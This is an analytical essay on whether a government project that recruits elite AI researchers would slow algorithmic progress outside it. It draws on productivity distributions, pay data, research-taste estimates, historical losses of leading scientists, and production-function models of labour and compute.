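| Everyone equal | 1% | 10% | 5,000 | 1 |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 9% | 39% | about 1,600 | about 40 times |
| Lognormal, sigma 1.5 | 20% | 59% | about 670 | about 265 times |
| Pareto, 80/20 | 53% | 73% | about 70 | about 1,500 times |

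The shares come from two formulas. For a lognormal distribution, the share of the top fraction p is Φ(σ − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off that fraction (2.33 for the top 1%). For the 80/20 distribution, the share is p to the power 0.139.

With a sigma of 1, hiring the top hundred would take less than a tenth of outside developers' research labour, and the project would need well over a thousand people to make a large difference. Under the 80/20 distribution, the top hundred would take more than half, and the next 900 would add only 20 percentage points. That distribution is hard to believe when taken literally, because the best researcher would supply over a quarter of the field's output. However, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023 came from one paper, which eight people wrote.

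One forum commenter guessed that between 25 and 1,000 departures would halve progress at the frontier, then raised the lower figure to 100. The guess starts from about 25,000 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which includes expected hiring and treats every employee as a researcher. Its author calls it uninformed. A range that wide is reasonable, because the number of departures that would remove half of all contributions varies more than twentyfold among the unequal cases in the table. (Removing half of the labour also need not halve the rate of progress.)

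All these figures hold only if the project can tell who will contribute most in future. In practice it would have to choose people by their past results, which depend partly on luck. Suppose sigma is 1.5 and half the variance in the logarithm of output comes from luck that doesn't repeat. The hundred people with the best records would then have produced 20% of past output but would produce only about 6% of future output. Choosing people by fame or pay would probably do no better.

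The distribution with a sigma of 1.5 and the 80/20 distribution differ mainly in the top few dozen people. The hundredth-best researcher contributes about 33 times as much as the median one under the first and about 29 times as much under the second, so asking researchers how good their colleagues are would not settle which is right. Settling it would require a record of each change that went into a company's models, how much compute it saved and who thought of it. AI companies could compile such a record from their internal experiments, but none has published anything like it.

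The closest substitute is the GPT-2 training contest that made Muon known. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses it as a log of contributions. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon cut the time by 21%, a bundle of known techniques by 32%, and a faster way of computing attention, imported from another project, by 30%. Two more records, one of them a software upgrade, cut it by 8% each. On a logarithmic scale, these five records account for about a third of the total gain, although they make up 6% of the list. This is unequal, but less so than the 80/20 distribution. It's also unclear who should get the credit for the known techniques and the attention method, which each saved more time than Muon but were other people's inventions. Muon's 21% also understates its value, since developers went on to use it in models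 with up to a trillion parameters.

Past success is some guide to which researchers will succeed again. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reported in 2016 that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of his or her papers, from the first to the last. They could explain scientists' records by combining luck, which differs from paper to paper, with a personal factor that hardly changes over a career. A project that hired everyone with one famous result would therefore also hire many people who had been lucky once.

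### What pay shows

Companies see their researchers' unpublished work, so what they pay might be better evidence than citations of how much a researcher contributes. Sanders and Schneier mention a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Axios reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the team at his company, Character.AI.

The most famous figure, signing bonuses of $100 million at Meta in 2025, is disputed. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) writes in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann of Anthropic both said the offers were real. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the number combined different kinds of compensation.

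Anson Ho's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (Epoch AI, 2026) roughly estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a superstar at a frontier company, where most colleagues earn around $1 million. If pay were proportional to contribution, the superstar would contribute as much as 30 of those colleagues or 600 postdocs.

Ho argues that we should expect large differences in pay even if superstars are only slightly better. The argument comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen, who tried in 1981 to explain why the best comedians and classical musicians earn so much more than the second-best. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* quotes him as saying that most of the audience "would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between them. Rosen's "superstar effect" requires that one person's work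 can reach a large market and that a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute. Recordings meet both conditions, because millions of people can listen to the best singer at once, and two mediocre concerts don't make up for missing a great one. Plumbing fails the first, since a plumber can mend only one sink at a time. In American wage data, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

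AI research meets the first condition because one improvement can go into a model that a billion people use. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and one candidate's judgement would make that spending 1% more productive than another's. The company could pay the better candidate up to $100 million more a year without losing money. For a university group that spends $1 million a year on computing, the same difference in ability would be worth $10,000 a year.

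Ho illustrates the second condition with a company that has enough chips for ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they learn from the same two. The company will pay a great deal for the superstar, because it can't get the third insight any other way.

This weakens pay as evidence for the hiring argument, but superstars are still hard to replace. Without its superstar, the company in the illustration loses a third of its insights, no matter how many very good people it has. That loss is far smaller than you would expect from a pay gap of ten or a hundred times.

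There are other reasons for high pay, and some have little to do with research ability:

- Researchers know trade secrets, including the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Wallstreetcn describes Chinese companies as buying "recipes" for training that exist mainly in people's heads.
- Many of the best-paid researchers manage teams. Noam Brown, Ho's example of a superstar, recently described himself as a manager.
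- Companies believe they are in a race for an enormous prize, so even a slightly better chance of winning may be worth a fortune. Hiring someone also keeps that person from a rival, which can be worth paying for even if it adds little to progress overall.
- Fame is valuable in itself. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disagrees with Rosen and argues that stars can emerge among equally talented artists, because audiences prefer artists whom other people also know. In AI, a famous recruit can bring in others, so a company may pay for the name.

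Pay also leaves out the other benefits of a job. Sanders and Schneier cite research showing that companies that let their researchers publish can hire them for about 20% less. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers fear AI will soon do much of their work, which gives them a reason to take as much money as possible now.

A comparison with China also suggests that pay depends heavily on what employers can afford. Top packages there reach 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Wallstreetcn reports that a few people on each company's model team earn over 100 million yuan (about $14 million), while ordinary researchers on core algorithms earn two to three million. Even the higher figure is less than half of Ho's estimate for American superstars. But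 Chinese companies produced three of the eleven methods in the previous section, so it seems unlikely that their best researchers are at most half as good as America's.

### Research taste

Ho's superstar has an ability called research taste. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, defines it as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The project's forecasters distinguish it from coding, which lets a company run its experiments sooner but doesn't improve them. When chips are the bottleneck, someone with twice the taste makes about twice as much progress with the same chips.

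For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which better choice of experiments alone would account for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected about 4 times overall. They also guessed that a real company, with its mix of researchers, is halfway between the two extremes on a logarithmic scale, which makes it 2.5 times as fast as the all-median company. If so, replacing everyone above the median with a median researcher would cut a company's research to 40% of its present speed.

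The survey was informal and very small, and its questions were about hypothetical companies. Later estimates are similar. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Eli Lifland raised his estimate of the ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate is also 4, and Brendan Halstead's is 4.35. The three work together, so their agreement is only weak evidence.

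These ratios are much smaller than the ones in the table. In the project's model, taste is lognormal, and "top" means about the best researcher in a thousand. A ratio of 4 then corresponds to a sigma of only 0.45, and the top 1% of researchers would have about 3% of the total taste.

But that fourfold spread is within a leading company, which has already turned away most applicants. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher there has 3 to 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Multiplying by 4 puts the very best at 12 to 40 times the world median. If the best of the 10,000 researchers in the example were that far ahead, the top hundred would have between 5% and 9% of the total. The highest guess therefore gives a share close to that in the lognormal case with a sigma of 1.

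Adding up individual taste probably understates what the top hundred contribute, since a research leader's choices also determine what dozens of other people work on. If a leader with excellent taste left and their successor chose worse directions, the whole team would get less done. But it isn't clear how reliably anyone can recognise good taste. When researchers scored proposals for safety research for Anthropic, 50 pairs of proposals allowed a direct comparison, and the researchers agreed on which was better 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

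### When extra researchers add less

How much a departure costs also depends on who else is searching for the same ideas. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Humans can reach all the apples, while AI agents can reach only the lower ones, a share λ of the total. Both find new apples at a rate proportional to the number still unpicked within their reach. Let x_H be the spending on humans and x_A the spending on agents, and let r_H and r_A measure how quickly each kind of searcher finds apples. Then

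share of apples remaining = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Without agents, this reduces to e^(−r_H x_H). Suppose one team of researchers is large enough to find half of the apples. A second team of the same size and quality finds half of what is left, or 25% of the total, and a third finds 12.5%. Four teams together find about 94% of the apples and five find about 97%, so losing one of the five lowers the share found by only about three percentage points.

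This assumes that the teams search without coordinating and don't have different strengths. Ho calls both assumptions debatable. Teams that divided the tree between them would waste less effort, and losing one would leave a larger gap.

The fifth team adds few apples to the total, but it halves the number remaining, just as the first team did. Cunningham and Shetty point out that human effort brings a constant proportional return in their model. If the remaining apples stand for the compute that a given capability still requires, outside developers with four teams would need twice as much compute as they would with five. Algorithmic progress is usually measured as a proportional saving, so we can't conclude from the model that losing good researchers is harmless just because many others remain.

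The model is more useful for the hiring argument if we substitute elite researchers for the humans and ordinary researchers for the agents. Elite researchers might only pick apples faster, in which case more ordinary researchers, or the same number with more time, could pick everything the elite would have picked. Or elite researchers might reach apples that ordinary researchers can't. If ordinary researchers can reach only 80% of the apples, the other 20% stay on the tree after the elite leave, no matter how many people search or for how long.

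In the training contest, Cunningham and Shetty count Muon as a deep contribution because it took original mathematical research. They count lowering a cap on the model's raw outputs from 30 to 15, which anyone could have tried, as a shallow one. But once someone has found and published a deep idea, ordinary researchers can use it and build on it, as later contestants did with an idea that one record-holder had borrowed from a 2015 paper on computer vision.

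## What happened to fields that lost leading scientists

The estimates so far count only elite researchers' own output, but their departure can also change what everyone else produces. The people who stay lose collaborators and teachers, which may make them less productive, but they also face less competition, which may give them room to do better work. The net loss to outside developers would be the departing researchers' output, adjusted for any change in the output of those who stay.

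The effect of losing leading scientists is hard to measure because they rarely leave at random. If a leading scientist abandons a field that is running out of ideas, the field would probably have slowed down anyway. Economists have therefore studied departures that had little to do with how the science was going, such as sudden deaths, political dismissals and emigration after the Soviet Union collapsed.

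### Collaborators and colleagues

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still doing research. They were 57 on average and had each published about 140 papers. The economists traced 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors at medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had lived. The co-authors' output, weighted by journal prominence, fell by about 8% and did not recover. Their output without the dead scientist also fell, by about 5%, so the loss was not limited to joint projects.

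A 5 to 8% fall in output is small for one co-author, but each star had 47 co-authors on average. If the losses were spread evenly, each death reduced the co-authors' combined output by as much as two and a half to four of them would normally produce.

The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas. Co-authors whose star had recently sat on a government grant panel did no worse than the others, which counts against the theory that stars had mainly helped them get money. Co-authors at the star's institution did no worse than those far away. Shared subject matter made more difference. The published coefficients imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and 6 or 7% for the rest. The fall also seems to have been larger when the star was heavily cited, though that estimate is less certain. Most of the pairs were no longer working together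 when the star died, and an average of nine years had passed since their last joint paper.

Working in the same building also mattered little in Germany. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. Most university professors were civil servants. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, counts 41 dismissals among 224 mathematics professors by the end of 1934, or 18%. Those 41 had written 31% of the professors' recent papers in leading journals, or 47% weighted by later citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematics professors, and David Hilbert told the Nazi education minister in 1934 that there was really no mathematics left there. Fifteen of the 33 departments lost nobody.

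*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) compared physics, chemistry and mathematics departments that lost scientists with those that didn't, over the period 1925 to 1938. Professors who stayed were no less productive after losing colleagues from their own department, even very good ones. An earlier version of the paper reported that professors' output did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors.

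AI researchers may be more exposed to such losses than German professors were. Many scientists in the 1930s still published alone, so a brilliant colleague in the same department might have made no difference to their work. People who train a large model together depend on each other's code and decisions every day, so losing one of them is more like losing a co-author than a departmental colleague.

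### Room for newcomers

A field can do well after a leading scientist dies even if that scientist's collaborators do badly. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some of them after long illnesses. They used an algorithm that groups medical papers by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active, and compared those subfields with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive.

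After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield and everyone else published 8.6% more. These figures exclude the dead scientist's own papers. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the subfields still produced about 5% more than they otherwise would have, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Most came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they drew on newer research and seldom on the star's work. The stars don't seem to have deliberately kept these people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on grant panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. The subfields of the most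 eminent stars gained the most newcomers. Fewer seem to have entered subfields where the star's collaborators were close-knit or received much of the funding, but most of these differences are not statistically significant.

A project that hired the leaders of AI might therefore free other people to try ideas the leaders had discouraged, but there are reasons to expect a smaller effect than in the life sciences. The newcomers to those life-science subfields did not publish more in total, because they wrote correspondingly less in the subfields they came from. When one small subfield loses its leader, thousands of scientists in neighbouring subfields can move in. If a project took the leaders of every part of AI at once, most of the newcomers would have to be students or people from other disciplines, such as physics. The subfields that gained most were also those where the star's research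 had been losing momentum, whereas a project would presumably try to hire people at their peak.

The emigration of Soviet mathematicians helped some of those who stayed and hurt others. More than a thousand left after the Soviet Union collapsed, including many of the best. In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that remaining mathematicians whose specialities lost many competitors tended to do better, while those who lost excellent co-authors did worse. Because salaries and research budgets also collapsed and much else changed for those who stayed, the comparison has to be between specialities rather than between before and after the emigration.

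In an earlier paper, published in 2012, Borjas and Doran studied American mathematicians after the emigrants arrived. Those whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive, and some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The emigrants' work made up for the lost American output, but there was no sign that it greatly increased the total. One likely reason is that the number of good university posts hardly changed, so Soviet mathematicians filled posts that would otherwise have gone to Americans.

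In AI, computing power is scarcer than research posts. If a company loses its ten best researchers to the project but keeps its chips, the next ten people get to run the experiments. If the chips go to the project too, or inspectors shut them down, the departures create very little room for other researchers. How much room the departures create therefore depends on what the agreement does with computing clusters, not only on the hiring programme.

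### Students and departments

The dismissals in Germany affected students more than they affected professors. Waldinger's 2010 paper covers all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. It compares students in departments that lost professors with students in departments that didn't, before and after 1933. The table shows the estimated effect of improving the average quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation, with quality measured by citations.

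| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations during their career | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of citations during their career | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and they come from the quality of the professors who left, not just their number. In ten of the 18 departments with dismissals, average quality rose because the dismissed professors had been cited less than their colleagues.

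Departments also took a long time to recover. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect did not last.

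The professors who stayed were as productive as before, but their departments suffered for a long time because they lost the work of those who left and could not fill most of the empty mathematics posts quickly. The mathematicians who left had written 47% of German mathematics' citation-weighted papers. If nobody else's output changed, the field kept 53% of its citation-weighted output until good replacements arrived. The students who might have become those replacements were receiving worse training.

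The German case is closest in size to the first section's example, in which the project took 45% of outside developers' effective research labour. But the German government was also driving away the people who might have filled the posts. Few foreign mathematicians wanted to move to Nazi Germany, whereas universities and companies outside a sanctioned project could still recruit from anywhere.

The emigrants also kept working. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger reported in 2014 that American inventors patented 31% more in the research fields of Jewish chemists who had fled to the United States from Germany. A similar gain would be an additional benefit of hiring for a government that wants its project to stay ahead, but not for one that only wants to keep a compute limit effective.

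### AI academics who moved to companies

AI researchers have also moved in large numbers, from universities to companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021 by linking publication records to confidential employment data from the US Census Bureau. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

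The people leaving universities were mostly young. Among academic AI researchers under 40, 4.4% moved to industry in 2010 and 6.6% in 2021. Since 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer paper, the increase in this age group has gone entirely to companies more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees. Of those working in American industry between 2011 and 2021, only 45% had been born in the United States and 19% had been born in China, which could be a problem for a project that vets people by nationality.

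Money was presumably one reason to leave universities for industry. Pay at the 99th percentile in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. In universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures leave out unexercised stock options and end before the past few years of bidding for AI researchers.

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to companies with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university. Three years later, those in companies were publishing 64% fewer papers than expected from the comparison, and their patents had increased by 530%. But the chance of receiving any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points, so most of them still received none.

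Patents and papers are also different kinds of output. Anyone can read a patent, but its owner can stop others from using the invention. Many improvements in training methods never appear in either form. These counts don't show whether the researchers became more or less inventive after they moved, but outsiders could read less of their work. For a project that published nothing, the fall in papers would be close to 100%.

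Akcigit and colleagues did not measure the effect on the coworkers and students who stayed behind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after a university lost AI professors to industry, its students founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors were tenured, worked at top universities, or specialized in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They think the most likely explanation is that the students learned less about AI. This agrees with what happened to German doctoral students, although founding a company is different from improving an algorithm.

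Meanwhile, AI as a whole kept advancing quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate almost threefold progress a year from 2012 to 2023, when much of this movement took place. This doesn't show that losing top researchers is harmless, because they were still working, with more computing power than any university could give them, and for most of that period companies published important results. Academics who had lost a colleague to Google could read the Transformer paper a few years later. The example is therefore of limited use for predicting what would happen if the same people joined a project that kept its results secret.

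### Losing access to research

Scientists can also lose access to the best research while keeping all their colleagues. This happened after 1914, when the First World War cut off most exchange between scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its allies. Foreign journals arrived late or not at all, and a boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued well into the 1920s.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists in fields where the most important recent research had come from the other side of the war with scientists in fields where it had come from home. The war disrupted everyone's work, but the first group's productivity fell further. They published fewer papers in top journals, produced less Nobel-nominated research, and introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared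 in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

A few excellent papers therefore seem to matter a great deal to other people's work. But any loss of the leading companies' papers would come from secrecy, not hiring. If the project hires someone from OpenAI who was no longer allowed to publish, outsiders lose no papers. If it hires a Stanford professor or a DeepSeek engineer, outsiders lose that person's labour and the papers he or she would have written.

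This affects whom a project should recruit. Universities and Chinese companies published seven of the eleven widely used methods in the earlier table. A government that wanted to slow outside progress might gain more by hiring researchers who publish such methods than by hiring better-known researchers whose work was already secret. That would also do more damage to open science, and some of these people would be hard to recruit because they chose their jobs partly so they could publish.

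### How much of this applies to AI

In the studies of deaths, each field lost one person at a time. In *Superstar Extinction*, the dead scientists' co-authors had worked with three other eminent scientists on average, and could turn to them for ideas. A project that hired most elite researchers would take many of these other collaborators too, so the loss per person would probably be greater.

A rough calculation shows how much the indirect effects might matter. Suppose again that the project takes 45% of outside developers' effective research labour, leaving 55%. If everyone who stays becomes 8% less productive, 51% is left. If each of them loses three important collaborators and the 8% loss compounds each time, 43% is left. If newcomers instead raise output by 8.6%, as they did among non-collaborators in the life sciences, about 60% is left. Even this highest figure is far below the original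 100%. These studies therefore give little reason to think that newcomers would make up for the loss of the elite's own work, provided that the elite produced as much as the example assumes. The studies also measure papers and citations, and nobody knows how closely either follows savings in training compute.

Expensive equipment makes the comparison less certain. Azoulay and colleagues warn that in fields that need such equipment, insiders are more likely to inherit a dead scientist's position because they control access to it. They found effects of about the same size in subfields with many large clinical trials, which also need a lot of money and organisation, but the sample was too small to be sure. Waldinger's finding that people mattered more than buildings comes from a time when mathematicians needed a library and chemists needed a modest laboratory, so it doesn't show whether an AI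 group would suffer more from losing a tenth of its researchers or a tenth of its chips.

Most of the effects were also slow. The fall in co-authors' output became statistically significant only three or four years after the star's death, perhaps because they were still using the star's last ideas and spending grants they already had. Newcomers took about five years to make up for that decline. A German doctoral student typically spent three years on a dissertation, and the consequences of worse training lasted an entire career.

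By comparison, outside developers with constant compute and a 100-fold shortfall would reach a dangerous capability in 4.2 years at the threefold rate. If AI research moved at the pace of academic biology, they would get there before most of these effects were complete, and only the immediate loss of the elite's own work would matter much. But a small AI experiment can take minutes, and new methods spread within weeks. Collaborators might run out of a departed researcher's ideas in months, and a talented newcomer might need only a few months to become useful. Both effects could then happen early enough to matter, and we can't tell from these studies which would come first.

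## How fewer researchers change the rate of progress

A field that lost 80% of its effective research labour would probably slow by less than 80%, because outside developers would still have whatever computing power the agreement left them. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much of their progress comes from people and how much from experiment compute, and on whether more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

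Economists model such questions with a production function, a formula that calculates an activity's output from its inputs. Here the output is the speed of algorithmic progress outside the project, and the inputs are effective research labour, L, and experiment compute, K. Both inputs equal 1 before the project hires anyone. In the example used throughout this section, the project hires people who supplied 80% of the labour, so L falls to 0.2. This is a large assumption because even under the 80/20 distribution, the most unequal of the four considered earlier, the project would have to hire the best 2,000 of the 10,000 researchers.

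### Combining people and compute

The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas function, named after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas. With equal exponents it is

speed = K^0.5 × L^0.5

Doubling both researchers and chips doubles the speed of progress, but doubling only the researchers raises it by 41%. Each input has diminishing returns, so a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would make progress only ten times as fast.

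After the departures, progress runs at the square root of 0.2, or 45%, of its former speed. The project would need to take 75% of the labour to cut progress by half, which is roughly what hiring would have to do to add years to a compute limit. Taking 45% of the labour, as in the first section's illustration, would leave progress at 74% of its former speed.

In a Cobb-Douglas function, these percentages don't depend on how much compute a developer has. A group with a tenth of the chips starts out slower, but losing 80% of its labour also cuts it to 45% of its earlier speed. That's hard to believe for a group with eight chips and fifty engineers, because most of the engineers would be waiting for a chip.

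A more general formula, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), drops this restriction:

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily people and compute can replace each other. They are substitutes if ρ is above zero and complements if it is below zero. Lorries and drivers are complements, because a firm with ten lorries gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver. The formula becomes Cobb-Douglas when ρ is zero. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

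If ρ = −0.5, L^ρ is 2.24 after the departures, and its average with K^ρ, which is still 1, is 1.62. Raising that to the power −2 gives 0.38, so outside progress falls to 38% of its former speed. The slowdown is greater than under Cobb-Douglas because the remaining compute is a poor substitute for the researchers who left.

Now suppose the agreement had already cut outside compute to a tenth. Progress would then have been running at 23% of its original speed before anyone left. The departures would cut it to 14% of the original speed, or 59% of the speed just before them. The table compares the same loss of people under other values of ρ. Each figure is the speed after the departures as a share of the speed just before them, with compute unchanged.

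| How people and compute combine | Full compute | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.5, σ = 2) | 52% | 34% |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0, σ = 1) | 45% | 45% |
| Complements (ρ = −0.5, σ = 0.67) | 38% | 59% |
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 20% | 100% |

If researchers and compute are complements, losing researchers matters less to developers who lack compute. If they are perfect complements, a group limited entirely by its chips isn't slowed at all, because it already had more researchers than it could use. If they are substitutes, a group short of compute depends on its researchers, so losing them slows it more.

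Losing nine tenths of the compute and four fifths of the labour leaves about 14% of the original speed under both Cobb-Douglas and the complements case with ρ = −0.5. The share of the slowdown due to hiring differs, because the compute limit alone would have left 32% of the original speed under Cobb-Douglas but only 23% under complements. A government that had already removed most outside chips would therefore get less further slowdown from its recruiting budget in the complements case.

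### Research taste when experiments are scarce

The opposite conclusion, that losing good researchers matters more when compute is scarce, also sounds reasonable. Suppose there are 100 ideas worth testing and ten of them work. A group with enough compute for 100 experiments finds all ten, however bad its judgement. A group with enough for only ten experiments finds one on average if it chooses at random, and five if it employs someone whose choices work half the time. Losing that person would reduce the second group's average from five discoveries to one, while the first group would still find all ten.

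People who reason this way can accept that researchers and compute are complements, but they disagree about what the best researchers contribute. The table treats these researchers' work as more of the same labour, such as writing code and setting up experiments, which is of little use to a group with few experiments to run. But if good taste makes every experiment worth several ordinary ones, losing it is like losing compute. In the formula, the loss then multiplies K, rather than L, by 0.2. With ρ = −0.5 and full compute, progress still falls to 38%. With a tenth of the compute, it falls to 27%, compared with 59% in the table.

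So when a group is short of compute, the effect of losing elite researchers depends mostly on whether they are valuable for the work they do or for the experiments they choose. Presumably they are valuable for both. The AI Futures Project's model treats the two separately. It combines coding labour and compute as weak complements, with ρ at about −0.16, and then multiplies the result by research taste. In that model, halving the field's taste halves progress, however much compute is available.

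### Ideas that get harder to find

So far the formulas give speed at one moment. Over several years, it also matters that easy improvements tend to come first. Economists usually represent this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI, algorithmic quality A improves at the rate

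Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here F is a production function like the ones above and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for parallel researchers duplicating or delaying each other's work. If φ is below 1, developers need ever more research effort to keep improving at a constant percentage rate. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have found φ well below 1, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

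In that paper's rough calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gets nearly the same one-to-one ratio of growth rates from OpenAI's figures since late 2022. If λ is 1, a one-to-one ratio means φ is about zero, so constant research effort adds a constant amount to A each year instead of a constant percentage.

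Suppose outside developers need a tenfold improvement in efficiency, and the departures cut their rate of progress to 45% of what it was. The table shows how long that improvement would take.

| Research labour and compute outside the project | Nobody leaves | The project takes 80% of the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing threefold a year | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
| Stay constant | 8.2 years | 18 years |

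If outside research effort keeps growing threefold a year, it returns to its old level within nine months, and hiring delays the improvement by only about eight months. If effort can't grow, the lost effort is never replaced, and the delay is ten years. Hiring therefore causes a much longer delay when the agreement also stops outsiders from adding chips and training new researchers. But freezing outside research effort would add about six years even if nobody left. The threefold rates quoted earlier also come from a period when effort was growing very fast.

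The long delays depend heavily on φ, which nobody has measured well. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting only the effort of language-model companies leaves out some of the work, because language models also use ideas from other fields. For example, residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network, came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the Jones model was built for economies whose research inputs grow by a few per cent a year.

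### Evidence from budgets and wages

How companies spend money gives one estimate of the exponents. If another dollar of compute produced more progress than another dollar of salary, a sensible company would move money into compute until both produced the same amount. In a Cobb-Douglas function, each input's share of the budget then equals its exponent. Ho and Whitfill guess that 59% to 75% of research spending at frontier companies goes to compute, which implies an exponent for labour between 0.25 and 0.41. At their central figure of one third, losing 80% of the labour would slow progress to 58% of its former speed, and the project would have to take seven eighths of the labour to halve that speed.

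Ryan Greenblatt, who writes about the automation of AI research, gives labour and compute closer to equal weight. Greenblatt estimates that progress would be about half as fast with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, which implies a compute exponent between 0.4 and 0.5. If labour's exponent is also about 0.5, a fivefold cut in labour would slow progress about as much as a fivefold cut in compute.

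These exponents describe small changes from the present mix of people and chips. Predicting the effect of losing four fifths of the labour also requires knowing ρ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If people and chips are substitutes, a company will respond by buying so much more compute per employee that compute's share of its budget grows, whereas if they are complements, that share will shrink. Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes.

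They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so these experiments became more expensive, yet companies spent a larger share of their money on them. This suggests that experiments and researchers are complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. For developers with a tenth of their former compute, the two results are close to the top and bottom rows of the first table. One implies that the hiring would cut the rate of progress to about a third, and the other that it would have no effect.

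Neither estimate is reliable. Changing how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute lowers the first from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 implies complements. The second has a more basic problem because they had no figures for research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. That paper, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

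The distinction between raw compute and near-frontier experiments would still matter under a treaty. If an agreement limits the size of a training run but leaves companies their clusters, as "Intelsat for AGI" proposes, they can run more experiments near the permitted size than before. They would then be short of researchers rather than experiments, so losing researchers would greatly slow their progress. If the agreement takes away their chips and sets a high limit on the size of a run, they would be short of experiments.

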